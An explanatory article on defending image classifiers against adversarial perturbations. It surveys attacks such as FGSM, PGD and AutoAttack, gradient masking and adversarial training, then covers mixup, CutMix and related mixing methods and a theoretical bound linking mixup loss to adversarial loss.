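# Training on mixed and synthetic boundary samples as a defence against adversarial perturbations

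## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the measurement of robustness

Training on mixed and boundary samples is a proposed defence for image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets them wrong. The defence aims to fill the space between classes with labelled training samples, so that a small change to an input no longer moves it into the wrong class.

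Mixup, the best-known way to make such samples, averages two training images and their labels, which adds almost no computation. Adversarial training, the usual defence, takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers are interested in a faster substitute. Published robustness figures for classifiers have often been far too high, so any substitute needs careful evaluation.

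### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an input x, here an image as a list of pixel values, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as the classifier's confidence in each class.

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). This boundary affects the prediction only where no third class has a higher logit. The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance from the nearest point on the decision boundary. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change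 an attacker may make to an input, and an adversarial example exists within that budget whenever the margin is smaller than ε.

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for combining the changes to many pixels into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker changes four pixel values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, from 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 108, 112, 148 and 152. Every value has moved by 8, so the L∞ distance is 8 and the L2 distance is √(4 × 8²) = 16. If the attacker instead raises the first value to 116 and leaves the rest alone, the L2 distance is still 16 but the L∞ distance doubles to 16. Under an L∞ budget of 8, the attacker could make the first change but not the second. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so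 they write this budget as 8/255, about 3% of the range. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such norm perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person; they used the common norms because earlier work had.

Changes this small can matter because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued this first for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n gets. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs of average weight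 had gone from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### The datasets and their usual budgets

Four image datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but in 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 32 × 32 images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Some older results are for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that are far easier to classify.

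*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual L∞ budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the usual L2 budgets as 0.5 and 3.0. Scores under the two norms are not comparable. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget. Rankings can also change with the budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2.

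Networks trained without adversarial examples have margins well below these budgets. Paiton and colleagues measured the margins on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained this way had 95.25% accuracy on unmodified images and 1.91% after an adversarial perturbation of L2 length 0.25. The researchers then searched for further directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the tenth such direction, a perturbation of the same length still reduced accuracy to 10.48%. The boundary is close in many directions, so a defence that moves it back in only a few of them leaves the attacker many others.

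### Attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's confidence in y falls. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction. This is the most damaging change the L∞ budget permits for a linear two-class model, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, because the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at a distance of ε.

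Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They overestimated PGD as people run it in practice, with a fixed step size and one particular loss.

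The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input that causes the intended misclassification. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a form of the attack that minimises the squared L2 distance from the original input plus a penalty that becomes zero once the attacker's chosen class has the highest logit.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together so that nobody would need to tune an attack by hand:

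- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. Its loss is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a loss built from the ratio of two differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on it. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
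- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

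AutoAttack attacks every model in the same way, which makes scores comparable but prevents it from exploiting the peculiarities of a new defence. The designer of an adaptive attack knows the defence completely and targets its weak point. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got past thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and it has held up fairly well as one. Scionis and colleagues compared it with the best results from a large pool of newer attacks. On 13 models under L∞, it scored between 98.3% and 99.7% of the best the pool achieved, though it did worse under L2.

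### Gradient masking

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, since a better attack might have found one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget, and a weak attack can make this bound too loose to be useful.

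When a measurement of robustness is wrong, the cause is usually gradient masking: the model gives attacks poor gradients, so they fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: operations with no usable gradient, randomness in the model or its input, and repeated passes through a network that make the gradient explode or vanish.

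Training on mixed samples involves none of these devices, but masking can occur without them. For example, a classifier might take a single input x between 0 and 1 and have confidence 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5))) in class B, so that it prefers class A below 0.5 and B above. An input at 0.3 has a margin of 0.2 whatever the value of k. At k = 10, the confidence in A is 88%, and the gradient leads an attacker towards the boundary. At k = 1,000, the confidence in A differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the gradient is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero. FGSM and PGD then stay where they started. A tester who allows perturbations of up to 0.25 would count this input as robust, although 0.51 is an adversarial example within that range.

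Croce and Hein found the same effect in a real CIFAR-10 model. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. The paper that introduced the defence had already reported a similar figure, 43.17%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD effective again. Another model had an accuracy of 89.48% under APGD-CE and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

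Defensive distillation, an older defence, is closer to mixing because it also uses soft labels, which divide their weight among several classes. The defender trains one network, then uses its output confidences as soft labels to train a second. This reduced the success rate of attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

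### Adversarial training

The defence that has best survived this kind of scrutiny is adversarial training, and it is the standard against which to measure mixing. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low even in that worst case. In practice, one runs PGD against the current model on each batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. If the worst-case loss is small everywhere, no permitted attack can succeed. However, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so there is no such guarantee for an actual network.

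Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with seven-step PGD, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so the measured robustness of a single model varied by ten points depending on the attack. The twenty-step figure was roughly right, since a published model of this kind had 44.04% accuracy when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack.

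Training on FGSM examples at large budgets gave no robustness to PGD, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces. Training on random noise also helps little. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while networks they trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of such examples. They argue that a random change has, on average, no component along the direction that causes the error. The same problem may affect any method that chooses samples without using the model, including mixing, although blends of two classes at least move the input toward another class.

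*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but says that it scales poorly to larger models, does not generalise to kinds of attack not used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Part of the difficulty is geometric. Mądry and colleagues point out that a simple boundary may separate the training points but cut through the ε-sized boxes around them, and that separating whole boxes requires a more complicated boundary and a larger network.

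### Three meanings of class separation

All these methods could be said to aim for sharper separation between classes, which can mean three things: a larger margin, which robustness requires; a greater distance between the classes in feature space (the space of values in the network's last hidden layer); or a more abrupt change of confidence at the boundary. A method may achieve one of these without the others.

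Distance in feature space is easy to inflate. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the weights of the final layer by ten moves the classes ten times as far apart without changing any output. A method that does more than rescale the features may still leave the margin small, since a tiny change to the input can move the features a long way. In 2019, Mustafa and colleagues proposed a defence that pushes the classes apart in the hidden layers and reported 32.32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 0.28% for the same defence.

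Raising k in the one-input classifier above can make the change in confidence arbitrarily steep without moving the boundary, and it adds gradient masking. Mixing with soft labels tends to have the opposite effect on steepness. An equal blend of a cat image and a dog image, labelled half cat and half dog, trains the classifier to be undecided midway between the two images and to change its confidence gradually along the line joining them.

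## How two training examples from different classes are mixed

The average that mixup takes of two training examples is a weighted one. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define the new input x̃ and its label ỹ as

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) are two random training examples, and the mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the first example's share of the mixture. Each original label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so averaging two of them gives a soft label.

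### The mixup procedure

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that each image gets a random partner.
3. Draw a value of λ from the Beta(α, α) distribution, where the trainer sets α in advance.
4. Average each image with its partner, and each label with the partner's label, using the weights λ and 1 − λ.
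5. Run the network on the mixed images, compute the cross-entropy loss against the mixed labels, and update the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing each image's partner from a separate batch, which worked no better. Blending three or more images at a time gave no further gain. Images are mixed only during training, and the network gets ordinary images at test time.

Suppose each image has two pixels. A cat image is (0.2, 0.9), a dog image is (0.8, 0.1), and λ is 0.7. The first mixed pixel is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 and the second is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the network trains on (0.38, 0.66) with the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. If it predicts 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog, the loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.76. The loss reaches its minimum for this label, about 0.61, when the prediction is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, so confidence in cat above 0.7 increases the loss.

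The idea of mixing examples comes from vicinal risk minimisation, which Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000. Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training points. A large network can memorise those points and behave erratically elsewhere. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each point with a distribution over its neighbourhood, or vicinity, and minimises the average loss on samples from that distribution. Chapelle and colleagues used a Gaussian vicinity, which amounts to adding random noise to the input and keeping the label.

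Mixup uses a different vicinity, which *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) describes as the straight line segments that join all pairs of training examples. The label changes steadily along each segment. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images give about 1.25 billion segments, but these fill almost none of the 3,072-dimensional space.

### How many samples fall between classes

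The Beta(α, α) distribution has a density proportional to λ^(α−1) · (1 − λ)^(α−1) and is symmetric about one half. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Smaller values of α make λ more likely to fall near 0 or 1, where the mixed image is nearly a copy of one of the two originals, and as α approaches 0, mixup becomes ordinary training. Larger values make λ more likely to fall near one half, where the two images are blended evenly.

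| α | Samples with λ between 0.4 and 0.6 | Samples with λ below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 6% |
| 8 | 57% | under 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the network underfit. Their ImageNet training therefore included few samples near the midpoint between two images. They tuned α for accuracy on ordinary images, so a defence might need a different value.

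Random pairing sometimes mixes two examples from the same class. With ten classes of equal size, a random partner comes from a different class about 90% of the time, so at α = 1 about 18% of all samples are blends of two classes with λ between 0.4 and 0.6. With 100 classes of equal size, 99% of pairs combine different classes.

Mixing across classes matters for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing one part of the method at a time, running each version with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. At the better strength for each, test error was 5.18% with standard training, 4.24% with mixup and 5.23% with mixing only within a class. Mixing images across classes but giving each blend only the label of the image that contributed more gave 5.17%, and softening the labels without mixing the images gave 5.02% at best. Most of the gain therefore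 depended on mixing both inputs and labels across classes. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that same-class mixing helps somewhat, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results at the weaker penalty, where it gave 5.23% error against 5.53% for standard training.

### How far mixing moves an image

Mixing changes an image much more than an attacker is allowed to. With λ = 0.9, a pixel whose value differs by 0.6 between the two images, like the first pixel in the example above, moves by 0.06, or about 15/255. This is nearly twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The change at that pixel stays within the budget only if λ is above about 0.948. If λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only about one sample in ten is that close to either parent at that pixel. The L∞ distance is the largest change anywhere in the image, so the share of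 whole images within the budget is usually smaller still.

Mixing also moves an image in only one direction, towards the other image, whereas an attacker can change each pixel value separately. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 200 passes through the data, so each image was mixed with about 200 randomly chosen partners.

Mixup also labels its examples differently from adversarial training. At λ = 0.9, it trains the model towards 90% confidence in the original class, whereas adversarial training keeps the original label unchanged.

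### Between-class learning

*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 mixing methods. Some of the main ones differ from mixup in which examples they pair, where in the network they mix them, or whether they blend whole inputs or swap regions.

Between-class learning always pairs examples from different classes. Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017) developed it for sound in *Learning from Between-class Examples for Deep Sound Recognition*, at about the same time as mixup appeared. They draw the mixing ratio r uniformly between 0 and 1 and train the network to output it, using no unmixed recordings in training. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the mixed label and the network's output. It differs from cross-entropy by an amount that depends only on the label, so both give the same parameter updates.

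The two methods differ more in how they weight the inputs. If one recording has ten times the amplitude of the other, and the trainer weights the loud one by 0.2 and the quiet one by 0.8, the loud one contributes 2 parts to the quiet one's 0.8. The label 0.2/0.8 is then badly wrong. Tokozume and colleagues replace the loud recording's weight r, here 0.2, with a corrected weight p, here 1/41, so that the amplitudes in the mixture match the label.

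The same researchers carried the correction over to pictures in *Between-class Learning for Image Classification* (2017). They subtract from each image its own mean μ and use its standard deviation σ, a measure of contrast, in place of loudness:

x̃ = [ p(x₁ − μ₁) + (1 − p)(x₂ − μ₂) ] / √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p = 1 / (1 + (σ₁/σ₂) · (1 − r)/r)

The division keeps the contrast from dropping. Without it, an equal blend of two unrelated images with the same contrast has about 71% of that contrast. With the division and the subtraction of the means, the mixed sample generally does not lie on the straight line between the two originals. This version lowered the CIFAR-10 error of one of the strongest networks of the time from 2.86% to 2.26%. Requiring the two images to come from different classes probably contributed little to this improvement, since it affects only about one pair in ten.

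### Mixing inside the network

Manifold Mixup (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) applies the same averaging to a hidden layer. For each batch, the trainer picks a layer k at random from a chosen set and runs the images and their shuffled partners through the network up to layer k. The trainer then averages the two sets of hidden values with weight λ, averages the labels with the same weight, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Training updates all the parameters, including those before layer k. If the set contains only the input layer, the method is ordinary mixup.

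Updating the earlier layers allows the network to resolve conflicts between the labels of blended images. Two pairs of images from the same two classes may produce blends at nearly the same point, one labelled 50/50 and the other 95/5. In pixel space those points are fixed, so the network can only predict something between the two labels. In a hidden layer, training can rearrange the features until the labels at each point agree. Verma and colleagues prove that an exact fit to every blend exists if the layers before k can produce any features and layer k has at least d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of classes. The features of each class then vary in fewer directions, and the researchers measured this flattening in networks trained on MNIST.

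Zhang and colleagues had already tried mixing at one fixed hidden layer, and every layer they tested gave a higher error than input mixing. On the same architecture, Verma and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 error of 2.95% for Manifold Mixup, 3.82% for input mixup and 4.83% without mixing. Varying the layer may explain the different outcomes, though the two groups' training set-ups were not identical.

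Rearranging the features does not necessarily enlarge the margin. Verma and colleagues say that their method pushes the decision boundary away from the data in some directions, but that full robustness would require doing so in all directions.

### Swapping regions

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write this with a mask M that is 1 where image A stays and 0 inside the rectangle:

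x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B
ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. CutMix draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and places a rectangle at a random position. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle is W√(1 − λ) wide and H√(1 − λ) high, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. For a 32 × 32 image and λ = 0.75, the rectangle measures 16 × 16 and the label is 0.75 A and 0.25 B.

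Yun and colleagues argue that mixup's images are unnatural and ambiguous at every point, whereas each part of a CutMix image comes from a single real photograph. On ImageNet, a standard 50-layer network had an error rate of 23.68% without mixing, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix.

However, CutMix produces fewer samples close to an original image than mixup does, because its samples lie further away at the same λ. A pixel inside the patch changes by the full difference between the two images, so the difference of 0.6 in the earlier example changes it by 153/255, rather than 15/255 under mixup, however small the patch is. If the differences are spread evenly over the image, a patch covering a tenth of it moves the image by √0.1, or about 32%, of the L2 distance to the other image. Mixup moves it by 10% at the same λ.

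*Patch augmentation* (2019) describes a similar procedure, in which a patch of one image covers part of another and the new label is a weighted combination of the two images' labels. It reports that accuracy rose from about 81% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from 52% to 68% on CIFAR-100. These gains are large, but the baselines were weak, because Zhang and colleagues' networks had about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without mixing.

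### Mixing text

Text methods average embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words or sentences, because words themselves can't be averaged. A mixed embedding corresponds to no particular sentence, which makes its label hard to check. *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns mixed embeddings back into readable text. It trains a small adaptor to convert a classifier's sentence embeddings into a form that a large language model accepts as input, and the language model then writes a matching sentence. Many of the sentences recovered from mixed embeddings belonged to neither of the two original classes.

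### When the label doesn't fit the mixed input

That mismatch is a known fault of mixing, which Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. The manifold is the set of inputs that count as valid examples of some class. When they averaged a handwritten 1 with a handwritten 5, the result looked much like an 8, but its label was half 1 and half 5. If the mixed image is identical to a real 8, no classifier can fit both labels, so the network underfits.

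Tokozume and colleagues start from nearly the opposite assumption. They found that a network with standard training classified mixtures of a dog's bark and rain as a baby's cry over a range of mixing ratios. They treat this as an error that training should remove, because a mixture of two classes of sound is unlikely to become a third. This assumption is reasonable for sounds, which people can hear separately in a mixture, but it fails for digits, whose strokes combine into other digits. Photographs are probably closer to sounds, since the average of a ship and a truck rarely looks like a frog.

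CutMix can also produce a label that doesn't match the image. If the patch taken from a dog photograph covers a quarter of the new image but shows only grass, the label still becomes one quarter dog.

One remedy is to avoid harmful mixes. Guo and colleagues' AdaMixUp trains an additional network to learn which mixing weights are safe for each set of examples. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that mixed samples can also conflict with one another, and proposes a local form of mixup instead. But restricting which examples can be mixed can increase the error, which rose from 4.24% to 4.98% when Zhang and colleagues paired each CIFAR-10 image only with its 200 nearest neighbours.

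*GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) first measured the harm done by intruding blends, defined as those whose nearest training example belongs to neither parent's class. Dropping these blends raised accuracy by more than one percentage point on 24 of 38 small tabular datasets and made little difference on the other 14.

Their own method keeps every blend and corrects its label. It first estimates, for each class c, a density p_c(x), which is high where examples of that class are common. One way is to fit a Gaussian distribution to each class. The new label then gives class c the share

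p_c(x̃) / [ p₁(x̃) + … + p_K(x̃) ]

where K is the number of classes. If the classes are equally common and the densities are right, this is the probability that an input at x̃ belongs to class c. Suppose a blend of classes 1 and 3 lands where the three densities are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.01. Mixup at λ = 0.5 would label it 0.5, 0, 0.5, while GenLabel makes it 0.05, 0.90, 0.05. Since the densities are only estimates, the trainer can also use a weighted average of the two labels, with a weight γ on the new one.

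Relabelling also addresses a problem that doesn't involve a third class. Mixup's label changes in proportion to λ, but the true class probabilities usually change slowly near each class and quickly in the middle. Sohn and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on three points, one per class, and found that the proportional labels gave one class a much smaller margin than standard training did. An S-shaped label, which stays near 1 or 0 for longer, gave a larger margin than standard training. So mixup's proportional labels can reduce the margin that robustness requires, at least in simple models. On 160 real datasets, with intruding blends removed, the S-shaped labels improved accuracy on 87 and reduced it on 50.

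Estimating densities over thousands of pixels is hard, so Sohn and colleagues also describe a version that uses hidden features instead. It trains one network in the standard way, fits the densities to that network's features, and uses those densities to relabel the blends for a second network. The new labels depend on how the first network represents blends it never saw in training. If its features for a mixture of bark and rain resemble those for baby cries, the second network will learn the same mistake.

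## Why mixing should limit the effect of small perturbations

There is a mathematical argument that training on mixup's blended images should protect against small perturbations, even though mixup moves images much further than an attacker may and sometimes gives them doubtful labels. *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) compares the loss that mixup minimises with an adversarial loss, which is the average loss after the worst perturbation of a certain size. The paper approximates both losses and proves that the approximate mixup loss is always at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss, so reducing the first also limits the second. The amount of protection depends on the size of perturbation covered and the quality of the approximations.

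### Mixup as training on moved images

Suppose there are two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and the model gives each input x one score f(x), which is positive when the model predicts class 1. Its confidence in class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and its loss for the label y is ln(1 + e^f) − y·f.

This loss is linear in y, so the loss on a blend labelled 70% cat and 30% dog is 0.7 times its loss with the label "cat" plus 0.3 times its loss with the label "dog". Over the whole training set, each pair of images occurs in both orders, so one can regroup the terms to let every blend keep the full label of its first image. After regrouping, λ follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution instead of Beta(α, α), which gives more weight to blends close to the first image.

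On average, then, mixup is the same as moving each image a random fraction 1 − λ of the way towards another training image and keeping its original label. Adversarial training also moves images and keeps their labels, but it uses the most harmful move. The average fraction under mixup, q, is α/(2α + 1), which is always below 1/2. It equals 1/3 at α = 1 and 1/7 at α = 0.2.

### The three extra terms

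A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. Zhang and colleagues expand the loss in the fraction 1 − λ, starting from the unmixed image, and drop everything beyond the second order:

mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

Write ∇f(xᵢ) for the gradient of the score at training image xᵢ, x̄ for the average training image, r for a random training image, and s for the average of (1 − λ)². The terms are then averages over all the training images:

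R₁ = q · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)
R₂ = (s/2) · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [∇f(xᵢ)·(r − xᵢ)]²
R₃ = (s/2) · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) (r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ)

- R₁ penalises a score that moves towards the wrong class on the way to the average image. Its weight, pᵢ − yᵢ, is the model's remaining error on the image, so the penalty fades as the model becomes certain.
- R₂ penalises any steep change in the score towards other training images, whether up or down. Its weight is largest where the model is undecided.
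- R₃ involves ∇²f, the curvature of the score, and penalises a score that bends towards the wrong class. It is zero for a linear model.

### The bound for logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest case, because its score is a weighted sum, f(x) = θ·x. The worst perturbation of L2 length η then points straight at the boundary and moves the score by η‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The second-order approximation of the adversarial loss at one image is

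ordinary loss + η |p − y| ‖θ‖ + (η²/2) p(1 − p) ‖θ‖²

This has the same form as the mixup expansion, with the remaining error in one term and p(1 − p) in the other. The proof matches the two expressions term by term.

In a simple example, the four training points are (2, 1) and (2, −1) in class 1 and (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) in class 0, and the weights are θ = (1, 0). The boundary is the vertical axis, and every point is 2 units from it. The scores are 2 for class 1 and −2 for class 0, so the model is 88% confident in the correct class for every point. With α = 1, q is 1/3 and s is 1/6. The last column of the table uses perturbations of length 2/3.

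| | Mixup loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.1269 | 0.1269 |
| First-order term | 0.0795 | 0.0795 |
| Second-order term | 0.0700 | 0.0233 |
| Approximate total | 0.2764 | 0.2297 |

The length 2/3 makes the first-order terms equal. Mixup's second-order term is larger, so the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss. The exact losses are 0.320 for mixup and 0.234 for the adversarial case, so the inequality holds for them too here, although the expansion leaves out about a seventh of the mixup loss.

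### Where the protected radius comes from

In general, the first-order terms match for an image xᵢ when η is q·‖xᵢ‖·|cos(θ, xᵢ)|, where the cosine measures how closely the image lines up with the weights. To get one radius for the whole training set, the theorem takes the smallest cosine, R, and a lower limit on the length of the images, written c√d for images with d pixel values:

protected radius = q · R · c√d

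For a linear classifier of this kind, ‖xᵢ‖·|cos(θ, xᵢ)| is the image's margin. The protected radius is therefore at most q times the smallest margin in the training set, or a third of that margin at α = 1. Perturbations that small could not have changed a prediction on a training image anyway. The bound adds a limit on how much the loss can rise within that radius.

The radius also depends on the classifier. If the boundary in the example is tilted by 45 degrees, it still classifies all four points correctly, but two of them are only 0.71 away from it. The theorem still holds, but the protected radius falls from 0.67 to 0.24. The inequality gives no reason to expect mixup to produce the upright boundary rather than the tilted one, so it doesn't show that mixup enlarges the margin.

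Mixup can even reduce the smallest margin, as in the three-class example given earlier, and Sohn and colleagues find the same with two classes. Their logistic regression has class 1 points at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and many copies of a class 0 point at (−1, 0). The best boundary is 0.71 from the nearest point. Calculated from the boundary angles they report for weights of length 25, this distance is 0.64 with standard training and 0.59 with mixup. As the weights grow, standard training slowly approaches the best boundary, whereas mixup doesn't. The theorem requires the points to average to zero, which these don't, but it does cover this model.

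Another drawback of taking the smallest cosine is that it can only fall as images are added. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which the radius stays above a constant however many images there are. This version assumes that the best-fitting weight vectors do not point in all directions and that a fixed share of inputs line up reasonably well with all of them. The constant depends on quantities that nobody has computed for an image dataset.

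### From linear models to networks

The same proof covers some neural networks once ∇f(xᵢ) replaces θ. The networks must be built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where a unit switches on or off. If the network has no added constants (biases), its score satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x almost everywhere.

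The radius for an image is then at most q·|f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖. The fraction, without q, is the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept changing at its rate at xᵢ. For a network, this is only an estimate of the margin, because the rate changes wherever the path crosses from one linear region to another.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cosines on 100 random points in ten dimensions, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The smallest cosine was 0.00002 before training and 0.061 afterwards, while several points had values above 0.8. The guaranteed radius at α = 1 is therefore at most about 0.06, or 2% of the length of a typical point in this dataset (about 3.2), though many individual points have much larger radii.

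### The conditions

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- There are two classes, and the loss is logistic.
- The model is linear, or is a fully connected ReLU network (optionally with max-pooling) without biases. Most image classifiers have biases or normalisation layers that add constants in the same way.
- The training images average to zero. One can subtract the mean image to arrange this.
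- The model classifies every training image correctly. Large networks usually reach this point during standard training.
- Both losses are second-order approximations.
- The radius depends on the data and on the trained model, so nobody can set it in advance.

The conclusion also concerns the average loss on training images, not robust accuracy on test images. Mixup's loss can't fall to zero because its labels are soft. With two equally common classes and α = 1, it can't fall below 0.25 even for a perfect fit. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so an average adversarial loss of 0.25 would still allow an attacker to succeed on up to 36% of the training images.

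### How far the approximation reaches

The fifth condition is the most restrictive because the expansion is reliable only when 1 − λ is small. But 1 − λ averages a third when α = 1, and many blends lie more than halfway to the other image. Zhang and colleagues found the approximation close for logistic regression and a small ReLU network on two-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. This is a much easier test than a deep network on photographs.

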